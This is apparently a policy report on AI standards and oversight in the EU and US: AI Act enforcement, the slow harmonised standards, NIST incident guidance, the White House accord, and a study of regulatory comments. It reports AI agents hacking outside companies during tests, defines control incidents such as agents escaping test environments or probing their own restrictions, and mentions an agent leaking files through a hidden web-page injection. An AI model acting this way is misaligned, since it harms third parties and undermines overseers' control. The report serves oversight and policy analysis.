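The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

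The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. One set of requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The other set covered safety and security, including independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The code mentions external evaluations but Article 55 of the Act does not, so the office seems to be using the code as a guide to what the Act requires. The Commission has not named the recipients, so it is unclear whether companies that have not signed the code were also sent the safety and security questions.

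Two incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 were a harder test. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes how an agent running on OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said some of its Claude models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests. Commission officials said both developers had informed them before going public.

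Researchers and civil society groups had already urged the Commission to use its new powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of those groups, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years. The Commission also faces opposing pressure from President Trump, who has threatened to retaliate over European fines on American technology companies.

By mid-October the AI Office was looking into both incidents, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

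*AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. But Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks that stem from a model's development. The answer may depend on whether the models were already on the market. If the exemption applies, the code's clauses on risks during development would depend largely on the companies' voluntary commitment, and the Commission would have little power to enforce them before release.

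## Europe's harmonised standards for high-risk AI

The code of practice covers general-purpose models. For high-risk AI systems, the EU followed its usual procedure and asked standards bodies for harmonised standards. The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it could significantly harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Annex III of the Act lists uses such as hiring, education, public benefits, law enforcement and border control. Annex I adds AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. The Act says only in general terms that these systems must be accurate, robust and open to human oversight. By early December 2026, three and a half years after the European Commission first asked for the standards, one of them had gained legal effect.

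### From request to presumption

In May 2023, the European Commission sent a formal request to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies whose members are national standards bodies. They were free to decline, but accepted and gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in June 2021. Experts apply to join the committee through their national standards body, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

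JTC 21's working groups write the drafts. The European Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven Commission officials have followed the work as "European Counsellors", who can attend and advise but cannot vote. A finished draft goes to public enquiry, where the national bodies have 12 weeks to vote and comment. The working group deals with the comments, and the national bodies then hold a formal vote.

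CEN and CENELEC can now publish the standard. The Commission then checks it against the Act before citing it in the Official Journal. Once the standard is cited, a provider that follows it gains a presumption of conformity, which moves the burden of proof to the authorities. A provider may instead prove compliance in another way.

The presumption of conformity covers only the legal requirements matched in Annex Z, the part of each harmonised standard that links its clauses to articles of the Act. If a standard covers a requirement only partly, the European Commission's revised request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), requires Annex Z to list what is missing.

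The revised request also limits the evidence that drafters can rely on. Standards must take account of the "state of the art", which the Commission defines as technical capability based on "consolidated findings of science, technology and experience" and accepted as good practice in the field. This need not include experimental research. The code of practice uses the same phrase to mean the forefront of research, which goes beyond best practice. A better method for finding a model's hidden flaws could therefore count as state of the art under the code as soon as researchers had shown that it works, while a maker of hiring software could wait until the method had become accepted practice.

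### Ten subjects and one finished standard

The Commission asked for standards on ten subjects. The table matches them with the main drafts that Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, listed in July 2026 in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). The prefix "prEN" marks a draft.

| Subject | Main document | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public enquiry from May 2026 |
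| Data governance and quality | prEN 18284, and prEN 18283 on bias | In draft |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Public enquiry from May 2026, publication planned for May 2027 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In draft |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In draft |
| Accuracy | prEN 18281, for computer vision only | In draft |
| Robustness | None among the main drafts | Unclear |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Public enquiry from May 2026, publication planned for January 2027 |
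| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026, cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In draft |

The enquiry dates come from the draft of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and from two entries in iTeh Standards' online catalogue, *prEN 18229-1* and *prEN 18282*. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records the citation of EN 18286. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a provider that follows this standard is presumed to conform with Article 17 of the Act.

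Article 17 requires providers to run a quality management system. In EN 18286, quality means compliance with the whole Act, as Smith explains in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, whereas in most industries it means meeting customers' requirements. A firm that follows the standard will have procedures for testing its systems, monitoring them after sale and reporting serious incidents. Standards still in draft will cover whether a particular system is accurate enough. JTC 21 has thus finished the standard that depends least on evidence about how AI systems behave.

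### What the Joint Research Centre does

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, compares existing standards with the Act and tells the drafters in JTC 21 what those standards lack. In February 2025, about a dozen officials from the JRC and the Commission's digital department reviewed all the draft harmonised standards. The Commission used to rely on outside consultants for such reviews, but for AI it uses its own staff.

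The JRC's most important correction is to how existing international standards treat risk. Its 2024 brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, points out that these standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisation that uses AI, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to people. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm.

A video-interview tool that marks down applicants who do not look at the camera could reject most blind applicants. They might be 1 applicant in 500, and few would ever learn why they failed. The employer would therefore face only a small chance of a lawsuit, while each blind applicant would probably miss out on a job. An employer could conscientiously manage the risks to its own business and still leave the tool unchanged.

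The JRC also reminded drafters that a document containing only recommendations cannot give a presumption of conformity, and warned that a long list of abstract requirements would be counterproductive. In line with the JRC's advice, JTC 21 wrote a new quality management standard instead of simply adopting ISO/IEC 42001, the international management standard for AI. According to BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026), ISO/IEC 42001 has no provisions on reporting serious incidents to authorities. The Commission's request also pointed toward a new standard, so it is hard to tell how much the JRC influenced the choice.

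In this role the JRC mainly explains the law to engineers and does much less to bring them scientific findings. The brief's five references are the Act, the 2023 request, a Commission webinar and two earlier JRC reports on standards and cybersecurity under the Act. Under the revised request, drafters must gather expertise on fundamental rights and data protection, but they are not required to consult any specific scientific assessment of AI. A finding from the International AI Safety Report can therefore inform these standards only if an expert on the committee happens to raise it.

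### The missed deadline and the new dates

In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC told the Commission that work on the standards was significantly delayed. The Commission issued the revised request in June 2025, partly to match the final text of the Act. It set a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later, which CEN and CENELEC missed.

The requirements for Annex III systems were due to apply a year after that. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a postponement, in which the rules would apply early if the standards and guidance were ready and on fixed backstop dates if not, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, kept the dates and dropped the early start. They reached a deal on 7 May 2026, which Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026) describes:

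| | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The first set of rules would have applied six days later. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to the late standards and to member states' delay in setting up the authorities that will enforce the rules.

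Under the Commission's plan, companies with experts on JTC 21 could have delayed their own obligations, up to the backstop, by slowing down the standards. With fixed dates, they gain nothing from slowing the standards unless lawmakers postpone the rules again. The drawback is that the rules will apply even if there are no standards to follow.

The Commission took three months to cite EN 18286 after its adoption. If the logging standard comes out at the end of May 2027 as planned, and the Commission again needs three months, providers will then have three months to adopt it. The revised request expires on 28 February 2027, before the planned publication date, so the Commission will presumably have to extend it.

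The postponement will also have effects after 2027. Once a provider has lawfully put one unit of a system on the market before the relevant date, it can generally keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. This exemption can therefore also cover Annex III systems launched during the extra 16 months. Providers that update their systems often will lose it soonest.

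### Why the standards are late

Bisconti and Galisai emphasise that test methods are immature. For example, a small change in the test data can cause a large drop in a model's performance. This helps explain why the main drafts include no general standard on accuracy or robustness.

The draft standard on logging entered public enquiry 15 months after the due date in iTeh's catalogue. Immature methods do not explain this delay, because deciding what a system must record, such as the time, the model version and the operator's decisions, needs little new science.

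The JRC blamed slow consensus for the delay. JTC 21's members often struggled to agree on which standards to start and what each should cover. At one point the committee's plan listed 37 pieces of work. The members also had to decide how much to take from international standards, which the Commission accepts only where they are compatible with the Act. The Commission made its first request about a year before lawmakers adopted the final text of the Act, so the Act was still changing as the members worked.

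The evidence for a shortage of experts is indirect. In September 2025, the standards bodies' Technical Board paused new proposals unrelated to the Commission's request. In October, it asked JTC 21 to have small groups of already active experts finish the delayed drafts, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). These measures suggest that a few people were doing most of the work, though they would also make sense if the committee had enough experts but they disagreed too often.

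According to ETUC, the new calendar set strict time limits for dealing with comments. Three more drafts then reached public enquiry in May 2026. Changes in procedure would not have helped those drafts much if the main obstacle had been a lack of good tests, so slow agreement probably caused much of the delay so far. Immature test methods will mainly limit what the standards can require.

### What an accuracy standard has to specify

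In its request, the Commission defines accuracy as a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, and warns against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", the share of cases a system gets right.

An example shows why. Suppose a government agency screens 100,000 benefit claims for fraud, and 1,000 of them are fraudulent. The system catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones:

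- fraudulent claims flagged: 0.90 × 1,000 = 900
- honest claims flagged: 0.05 × 99,000 = 4,950
- statistical accuracy: (900 + 94,050) / 100,000 ≈ 95%

A system that never flagged anyone would score 99% and be useless. The first system scores 95%, but 85% of the people it flags are honest.

A drafter therefore has to require both error rates, which is easy enough, but specifying the test data is harder. If 10% of the claims in the test set were fraudulent, instead of the 1% found in real use, the same system would flag 9,000 fraudulent claims and 4,500 honest ones. Only a third of the people flagged would be honest, so the test would make the system look far more trustworthy than it is. The standard has to state how closely the test set must match the people the system will judge, but a provider may not know how well it matches them until the system is in use.

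The standard must also specify how many people from each group the test must include. If the test includes 100 honest claimants from a small minority, a measured false-flag rate of 5% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. The test might therefore not reveal that the group's true rate is almost twice the average.

No study can determine how many honest families an agency may investigate to catch one fraudster. The acceptable error rate also depends on what happens after a claim is flagged. A 5% rate does limited harm if caseworkers reliably clear honest claimants within a day, but much more if they tend to trust the system. Drafters would need evidence on how often caseworkers catch wrong flags, but the UN's scientific panel found that nobody has yet turned human oversight into a measurable requirement.

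The JRC wants standards to require each provider to show that its own choices, such as metrics and thresholds, are appropriate and effective. It does not expect standards to set a metric and threshold for every system. Bisconti and Galisai would add sector standards with numerical thresholds. For a medical triage tool, these would include the minimum shares of sick patients to detect and healthy patients to clear, for a stated frequency of the disease.

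The Digital Omnibus calls on the Commission to request further standards for AI in products such as medical devices, and those standards could contain numbers of this kind. That passage does not cover AI used in hiring or public benefits.

### Do providers write their own rules?

Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* argues that AI providers are doing the work that standards bodies have left undone. The law requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but no standard explains what that means, so the provider has to decide for itself and record its decision in its compliance documents. When the system harms someone, a court or regulator has only those documents to judge it against. If the court accepts them, the provider's interpretation becomes what the law means in practice.

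In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used an algorithm to flag claims for fraud and wrongly accused about 26,000 families, disproportionately those with immigrant parents. According to Just Security, nothing outside the agency forced a correction because there was no published standard for an acceptable error rate. A standard might have helped, but only if it had limited the error rate or required the agency to publish it. If the standard had let the agency justify its own threshold, the agency might well have carried on.

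The postponement weakens the argument for now, because providers do not have to certify Annex III systems under the Act until December 2027. Courts can also reject a provider's interpretation, as Just Security accepts. But the problem may remain once the standards are in place, because providers will still choose their own thresholds if the accuracy standard follows the JRC's approach. Most providers will also assess their own conformity, since among Annex III systems only biometric ones can currently require an outside assessor.

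Just Security proposes a useful test for any rule: whether a regulator can judge a provider against something other than the provider's own choices. A standard that required providers to measure both error rates on representative data would pass this test for the measurement method, even if it didn't set acceptable error rates.

Having waited can also be defended, because a method can stay in use for decades once it is in the rules. American employers still check their hiring tests against federal guidelines from 1978, which the government wrote for paper-and-pencil tests. Just Security cites these guidelines as a good example of legal and technical experts working together, but nobody has written an equivalent for machine learning.

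A poor European standard would also legally protect the systems that meet it. If JTC 21 had quickly adopted a popular benchmark as its accuracy test and the questions had later leaked into training data, systems that passed would still have had the presumption of conformity, and authorities would have had to prove that those systems broke the law. Once someone finds a flaw in a cited standard, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

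This is a good reason to wait before setting test methods and thresholds, but it does not justify the delay to logging rules. Early rules on keeping logs and reporting error rates would have carried little risk of standardising a bad test, and they would have produced some of the evidence that JTC 21 now lacks.

### Who sits on the committee

Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, examined 143 members of JTC 21. It found that 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from academia and 9% from civil society, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The Commission says it holds no documents showing the experts' affiliations, so it cannot confirm or correct these figures. The shares are an imperfect measure of power because national bodies cast the votes, although the experts write the text those bodies vote on.

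In February 2024, JTC 21 met in Microsoft's offices in Dublin. When asked whether this was a conflict of interest, the European Commission (2025) replied that the national standards body hosting a meeting chooses the venue, and that the next meeting was held at a university. The cost of taking part matters more than the venue, and a large company can afford it more easily than a small charity can.

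Civil society groups can take part in three ways. Their experts can apply to a national standards body. Groups with partner or liaison status at JTC 21 can comment on drafts, while the national bodies vote. Seventeen organisations have this status, including ETUC, the consumer group ANEC and Equinet, a network of equality bodies. ANEC helped to draft EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Anyone in a member country who has a stake can also comment during the public enquiry without joining a standards body.

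The measures of October 2025 made the enquiry less useful to these groups. CEN and CENELEC can now publish a draft without a formal vote if the national bodies approve it at the enquiry, and leave the comments for the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A trade union could therefore identify a serious gap and still see the standard published unchanged. The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned the faster procedure could undermine consensus. EN 18286 still went through a formal vote, which closed in June 2026 (iTeh Standards, *Artificial intelligence*).

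Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry in September 2025. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants name their clients. The Commission accepted that it must monitor the process closely, but maintained that drafting is a private activity and that it cannot interfere with the technical substance.

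The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing finished harmonised standards. As the European Ombudsman pointed out, the court did not decide whether the same applies to minutes and lists of participants. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to improve transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Publishing the minutes could help outsiders trace what evidence JTC 21 considered for each clause.

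## United States: NIST guidance and the White House minimum standards

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, although California has its own statute on frontier AI. Federal agencies publish voluntary guidance, much of it from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is part of the Department of Commerce. In September 2026 the White House also reached a one-page accord with six AI companies. The companies have promised to put minimum standards for their safety controls in place by 31 January 2027.

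### A measurement agency and its AI centre

NIST's original job was measurement, and it still maintains the national references for quantities such as time and mass and develops test methods that industries can share. It has no power to regulate AI companies. American policy leaves most standards to private bodies, and a 1995 law requires federal agencies to use private standards where they can. NIST therefore influences AI standards mainly through research, guidance and the staff it sends to committees.

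NIST's AI centre has had three names in three years. *Unpacking New NIST Guidance on Artificial intelligence* (Miller, 2024) explains that the Biden administration created it as the US AI Safety Institute to carry out parts of a 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and that June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 29 September 2026 Trump told the executive branch to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence" in its communications, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). By mid-October the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "SI" in a federal document now means AI, so guidance on "SI incidents" applies to the models that companies are training today.

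### From a risk framework to zero drafts

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework groups an organisation's work into four functions: "govern" (assign responsibility), "map" (find out where a system could do harm), "measure" and "manage". NIST leaves the tolerable level of risk to each organisation, so two firms can follow the framework and accept very different risks. NIST planned a formal review by 2028, but in July 2025 the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell NIST to delete the framework's references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. The plan cited no new evidence about AI risks.

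In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, with more than 200 suggested actions for twelve kinds of risk. Miller reports that NIST concentrated on risks with an "existing empirical evidence base". It said more speculative risks were hard to estimate because outsiders could see little of the training data and the science of measuring AI was immature. The International AI Safety Report later did the opposite, narrowing its scope to emerging risks because scientific understanding of them is weakest. NIST's choice suits guidance on what firms should do, since nobody can check whether an action reduces a risk that can't be measured. But the guidance will lag behind the evidence unless NIST revises it often.

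NIST did not apply this rule strictly. The twelve categories include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, although the evidence on this was thin and disputed in 2024. NIST left out harm to workers and the labour market, which many groups had asked it to add, according to Jessica Newman of the University of California, Berkeley. Economists had already published studies of generative AI at work by then, so a lack of evidence probably does not fully explain the omission.

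On the same day as the profile, the AI Safety Institute published draft guidelines on the misuse of powerful models. Under these guidelines, developers should anticipate how somebody might misuse a model, measure that risk, and manage it before release. In early 2026 the centre published draft guidelines on how to choose, run and report automated benchmark tests of language models, but these do not set a pass mark. In July 2026 NIST also launched a programme that tests models on sequestered data, according to ExecutiveGov. Developers cannot train on test questions they have never seen, so this should reduce the leaks that make public benchmarks unreliable.

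All of this is guidance from a single agency. To get material into formal standards, NIST began a pilot project in 2025 to write what it calls "zero drafts". NIST picks a topic, collects views from anyone who wants to contribute, writes a preliminary text, and offers it to a private standards body, which can change it freely. The first two topics were the documentation of models and datasets, and methods for testing AI systems.

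A zero draft saves a committee the months it would spend producing a first text, and it lets people who cannot afford to sit on the committee comment. It does not shorten the later negotiation and voting. In Europe, good first drafts might have helped the members of JTC 21 settle what each standard should cover, but not which standards to start. Writing the first draft also gives NIST a good deal of influence, because committees tend to amend the text in front of them rather than start again.

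### How the October 2026 practices came about

NIST's quickest guidance so far concerns AI agents that act outside their limits while a company is training or testing them. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST wrote with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), contains ten voluntary practices for preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

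The work began with the AI Action Plan of July 2025. Besides the changes to the risk framework, the plan asked the government to add AI to existing doctrine on incident response, so that a failing AI system would do little damage to critical services. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quoted this passage to open a NIST workshop on 14 May 2026, in which more than 400 people took part. NIST's published agenda has sessions on attacks against AI systems and on misuse and malfunction, but none on training or pre-release testing.

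At the workshop, In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works for American intelligence agencies, presented its analysis of 169 AI incidents. The analysis dates from 2021, before companies were selling agents that could carry out long tasks alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, contributed definitions. Its slides, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguish the continuous exchange of safety information from formal reports to a government body. Participants also said that investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because an AI system may behave differently under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

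The break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July provided better evidence. Hugging Face, one of the victims, had sent a speaker to the May workshop for a panel on AI agents. CyberScoop, a trade publication quoted by The Vanguard USA, noted that the October guidance followed a summer in which several companies reported such escapes. The guidance covers the kind of situation that the May agenda had left out, so the incidents probably determined its scope, though the timing cannot show which of the ten practices came from them.

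The agencies built the practices on NIST's existing guidance for cybersecurity incidents and on CAISSI's experience of testing frontier models securely. NIST had also built on existing work in 2024, when it adapted its secure software guidance to AI. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told Miller at the time that this was better than "reinventing the wheel". Established practices have a record in ordinary software, but it is less clear whether they work as well against an agent that searches for gaps in its own restrictions. The agencies tell developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit such gaps.

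Members of Task Group 8 in NIST's AI consortium commented on the text. The group is for organisations that develop and evaluate highly capable agents, so companies that have had incidents may have helped shape the advice on handling them. The announcements do not include what the members asked for, so outsiders cannot tell whether their comments made the practices stricter or looser.

NIST, NSA and CISA published the practices on 16 October, five months after the workshop. By comparison, the general guidance that the practices build on took a year to go from public draft to final version, according to NIST's *Incident Response*. The workshop report came out on 2 November, 17 days after the practices it was supposed to inform (NIST, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). It still describes the practices and the meetings of Task Group 8 as future work (summarised in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines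 AI Incident-Response Road Map*). In 2011, ICRP also announced its reduced dose limit for the eye before finishing its evidence report. But ICRP had been reviewing long-term studies for years, whereas the American agencies were responding to events of the previous few months.

NIST plans to revise its general guidance on incidents. One part would cover cyberattacks on AI systems, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. The road map sets no deadlines.

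### What counts as an "SI control incident"

The document's new definitions may stay in use longer than the rest of it. An "SI control incident" is an event in which an AI agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator has set, whether those limits define the task or protect human oversight. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take the action. A "near-miss" is an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

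In a cybersecurity incident, somebody's system or data is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the problem. One event can be both, and the difference is easiest to see in examples:

| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| During a test, an agent breaks into another company's server without instructions to do so | Yes | Yes, for the other company |
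| An agent spends its operator's money without permission | Yes, if significant | Not necessarily |
| An agent leaks files because an attacker hid an instruction on a web page | No, because the attacker directed it | Yes |
| An agent tries to leave its test environment, and a network rule stops it | Probably a near-miss | Depends on how close it came |

Excluding attacks is sensible because a model that follows a hidden instruction needs a different remedy from one that breaks out unprompted. The boundary is less clear when an operator gives a broad order. If a tester tells an agent to obtain a file by any means available, and it breaks into an outside system to get it, the company could argue that it had instructed the agent to do so. But the definition also covers "implicit" limits, which supports the opposite reading.

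The word "significant" has no threshold either. The agencies list severity scores as an area for future work and meanwhile ask each organisation to write its own criteria, so two companies could have identical events in a year and report different numbers of incidents.

The practices could become a source of evidence because they ask companies to send CAISSI and the NSA information about incidents and near-misses, beyond what the law already requires. These reports would show which controls fail and how, evidence that the workshop could not provide. But a rise in voluntary reports might come from more incidents or from more willingness to report them. The government has begun to press companies to report. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how a new White House task force told AI developers in October to report incidents. A Senate bill would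 require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

The practices could also gain some legal weight without a new statute. Writing in the National Law Review, Frances Green, a lawyer who belongs to a task force of NIST's consortium, expects them to become the benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. She also expects the definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. Her prediction fits how American courts treat recognised standards in negligence cases. The agencies, however, state that the document is not legal or compliance guidance.

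### Six companies and five deadlines

The White House has relied on voluntary commitments from developers throughout 2026. In June, Trump ordered a voluntary scheme that would let the government examine frontier models before release. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) describes it as focused more on cybersecurity and national security than on AI safety in general.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (listed as xAI in early reports) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Meta had refused to sign the EU's code of practice, while Amazon and Microsoft signed the code but not the accord. The accord gives regulators no role, which may explain why Meta found it easier to accept.

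Each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure that the models do not hack into systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator will also check it. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the reports and make sure that problems are fixed. The accord does not set a common test method or name an auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes.

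The accord had no dates. The companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company will do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
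| Publish a plan and schedule for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring minimum internal standards for the controls into effect | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The auditors have no deadline, and the companies will hire them a month before the standards are due. Until then, an auditor can report what a company does but not whether it does enough.

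The accord also does not explain what makes an auditor independent. A contractor under the company's control would still be a first-party assessor, so independence will depend on the contracts. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and so has a commercial interest in the question, but the accord does not answer it.

### Who is writing the minimum standards

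As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly named the people drafting the minimum standards or the evidence they are using. In a statement quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House calls them "minimum internal standards for internal controls". The word "internal" suggests that each company will write its own. The accord also commits the companies to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, so they may agree on a common text. Either way, the companies would write the standards that cover their own models.

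The government's role in the drafting is unclear. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, and Stan's list of officials at the December meeting includes the White House's science adviser but nobody from NIST. NIST's October practices would still be an obvious starting point, because they address the same danger, a model gaining unauthorized access to systems, and also recommend outside auditors.

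The task force has 120 days to prepare a report on the risks and opportunities of AI. The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the period is counted from 4 October, when Trump announced the task force, or about two weeks later if it is counted from the start of the task force's work in mid-October. The report could have served as an evidence base for the companies' standards, but the companies will have to finish the standards before the report is complete, unless the task force reports early.

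The six companies have just over eight weeks from the December meeting. The EU code took nine months, and an ISO standard takes at least 18. Eight weeks is enough time to write down existing practice, which would be useful if some of the six do less than the others, but far too little to establish how well a control works. A minimum standard could require a monitoring system to catch all of 299 staged attempts at forbidden actions, which is the test for a miss rate below 1%. But the companies would be choosing both the pass mark and the kinds of attempt to stage for their own products.

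The accord is voluntary, but it could gain legal force later. It states that it may make sense to "codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did so, standards that six companies had written by January could become the starting point for the law. American consumer law also prohibits deceptive claims, so a company that publicly promised an audit and never carried it out might face legal action.

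### What 2,664 public comments contain

The companies can write their minimum standards without consulting anyone else, but a federal agency that makes a binding rule usually has to publish a proposal, invite public comments and consider them. Agencies also consult the public on guidance and plans. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines what evidence people submit in consultations about AI.

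The researchers searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and found 40 consultations ("dockets") from ten agencies that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response. These had drawn 13,698 comments. They removed the 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and then dropped duplicates from mass campaigns, supplementary attachments and unreadable files. This left 2,664 comments, 709 of them from businesses.

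A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then extracted the citations. The researchers wrote separate prompts for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists, and checked the output against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. The model found 90% of the sentences that contained a citation, and 82% of the sentences it returned were correct. The researchers classified each source as a research article, legal source, government resource or website. When simple rules could not determine a source's type, they used a second model, Claude Opus 5, and kept only its high-confidence answers. They checked 623 of those answers by hand and found 620 correct.

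Longer comments cite more, so the researchers compared groups at equal length:

| Commenter | Citations of all kinds, relative to business | Research articles, relative to business |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 times | About 8 times |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 times | 3.4 times |
| Government bodies | 2.2 times | 5.6 times |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 times | No clear difference |
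| Individuals | 0.6 times | 0.6 times |

A business comment of typical length contains about four citations, compared with nearly ten in a university comment of the same length. The eightfold gap for research articles is uncertain (95% confidence interval about 4.6 to 14.6), but even the lower end is large, and extraction errors are unlikely to explain it. Trade associations cite laws at more than three times the rate of the businesses they often represent, which looks like a division of labour.

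Of the 4,451 citations to research articles, 41.9% were to preprints, which had not been peer reviewed when the comment was submitted. The share ranged from 26% for trade associations to 51% for civil society groups, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for comment length and repeat commenters. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and more of the recent ones may follow. Regulators who ignored preprints would miss about two-fifths of the cited research, probably the newest part.

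About 56% of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited their own organisation's work at least once, and 38 of them made 55% of all the self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. Among the research works that universities cited, 40% were their own, compared with 16% for businesses. These counts do not support the statement in Tran and colleagues' discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. When businesses did cite their own research, 64% of it was in preprints, compared with 39% for universities, but this comparison is based on only 117 business self-citations.

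### Does this count against industry capture?

Regulatory capture means that an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. In one form, information capture, companies submit so much technical material that regulators and other groups cannot keep up. Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone have this effect in AI policy. Businesses supplied less cited evidence than almost everyone else.

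This finding is narrow, partly because the most common type of source was the website, and the researchers do not know what most of those sites contain. AI companies often publish technical reports on their own sites, so some sources counted as websites may be technical evidence from industry. A university that cites a company's paper is counted as supplying research, even though the evidence came from the company. Companies' more serious information advantage lies in what they do not disclose, such as internal test results, which a count of citations cannot detect.

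Companies can also reach officials through lobbying, congressional testimony and the press. The minimum standards under the accord came out of private meetings, which a study of public comments would not cover. Influence also does not depend on how many sources a comment cites. Tran and colleagues review earlier research which found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have a disproportionate effect on final rules. The new study does undermine the claim that companies win through comments because they offer more evidence.

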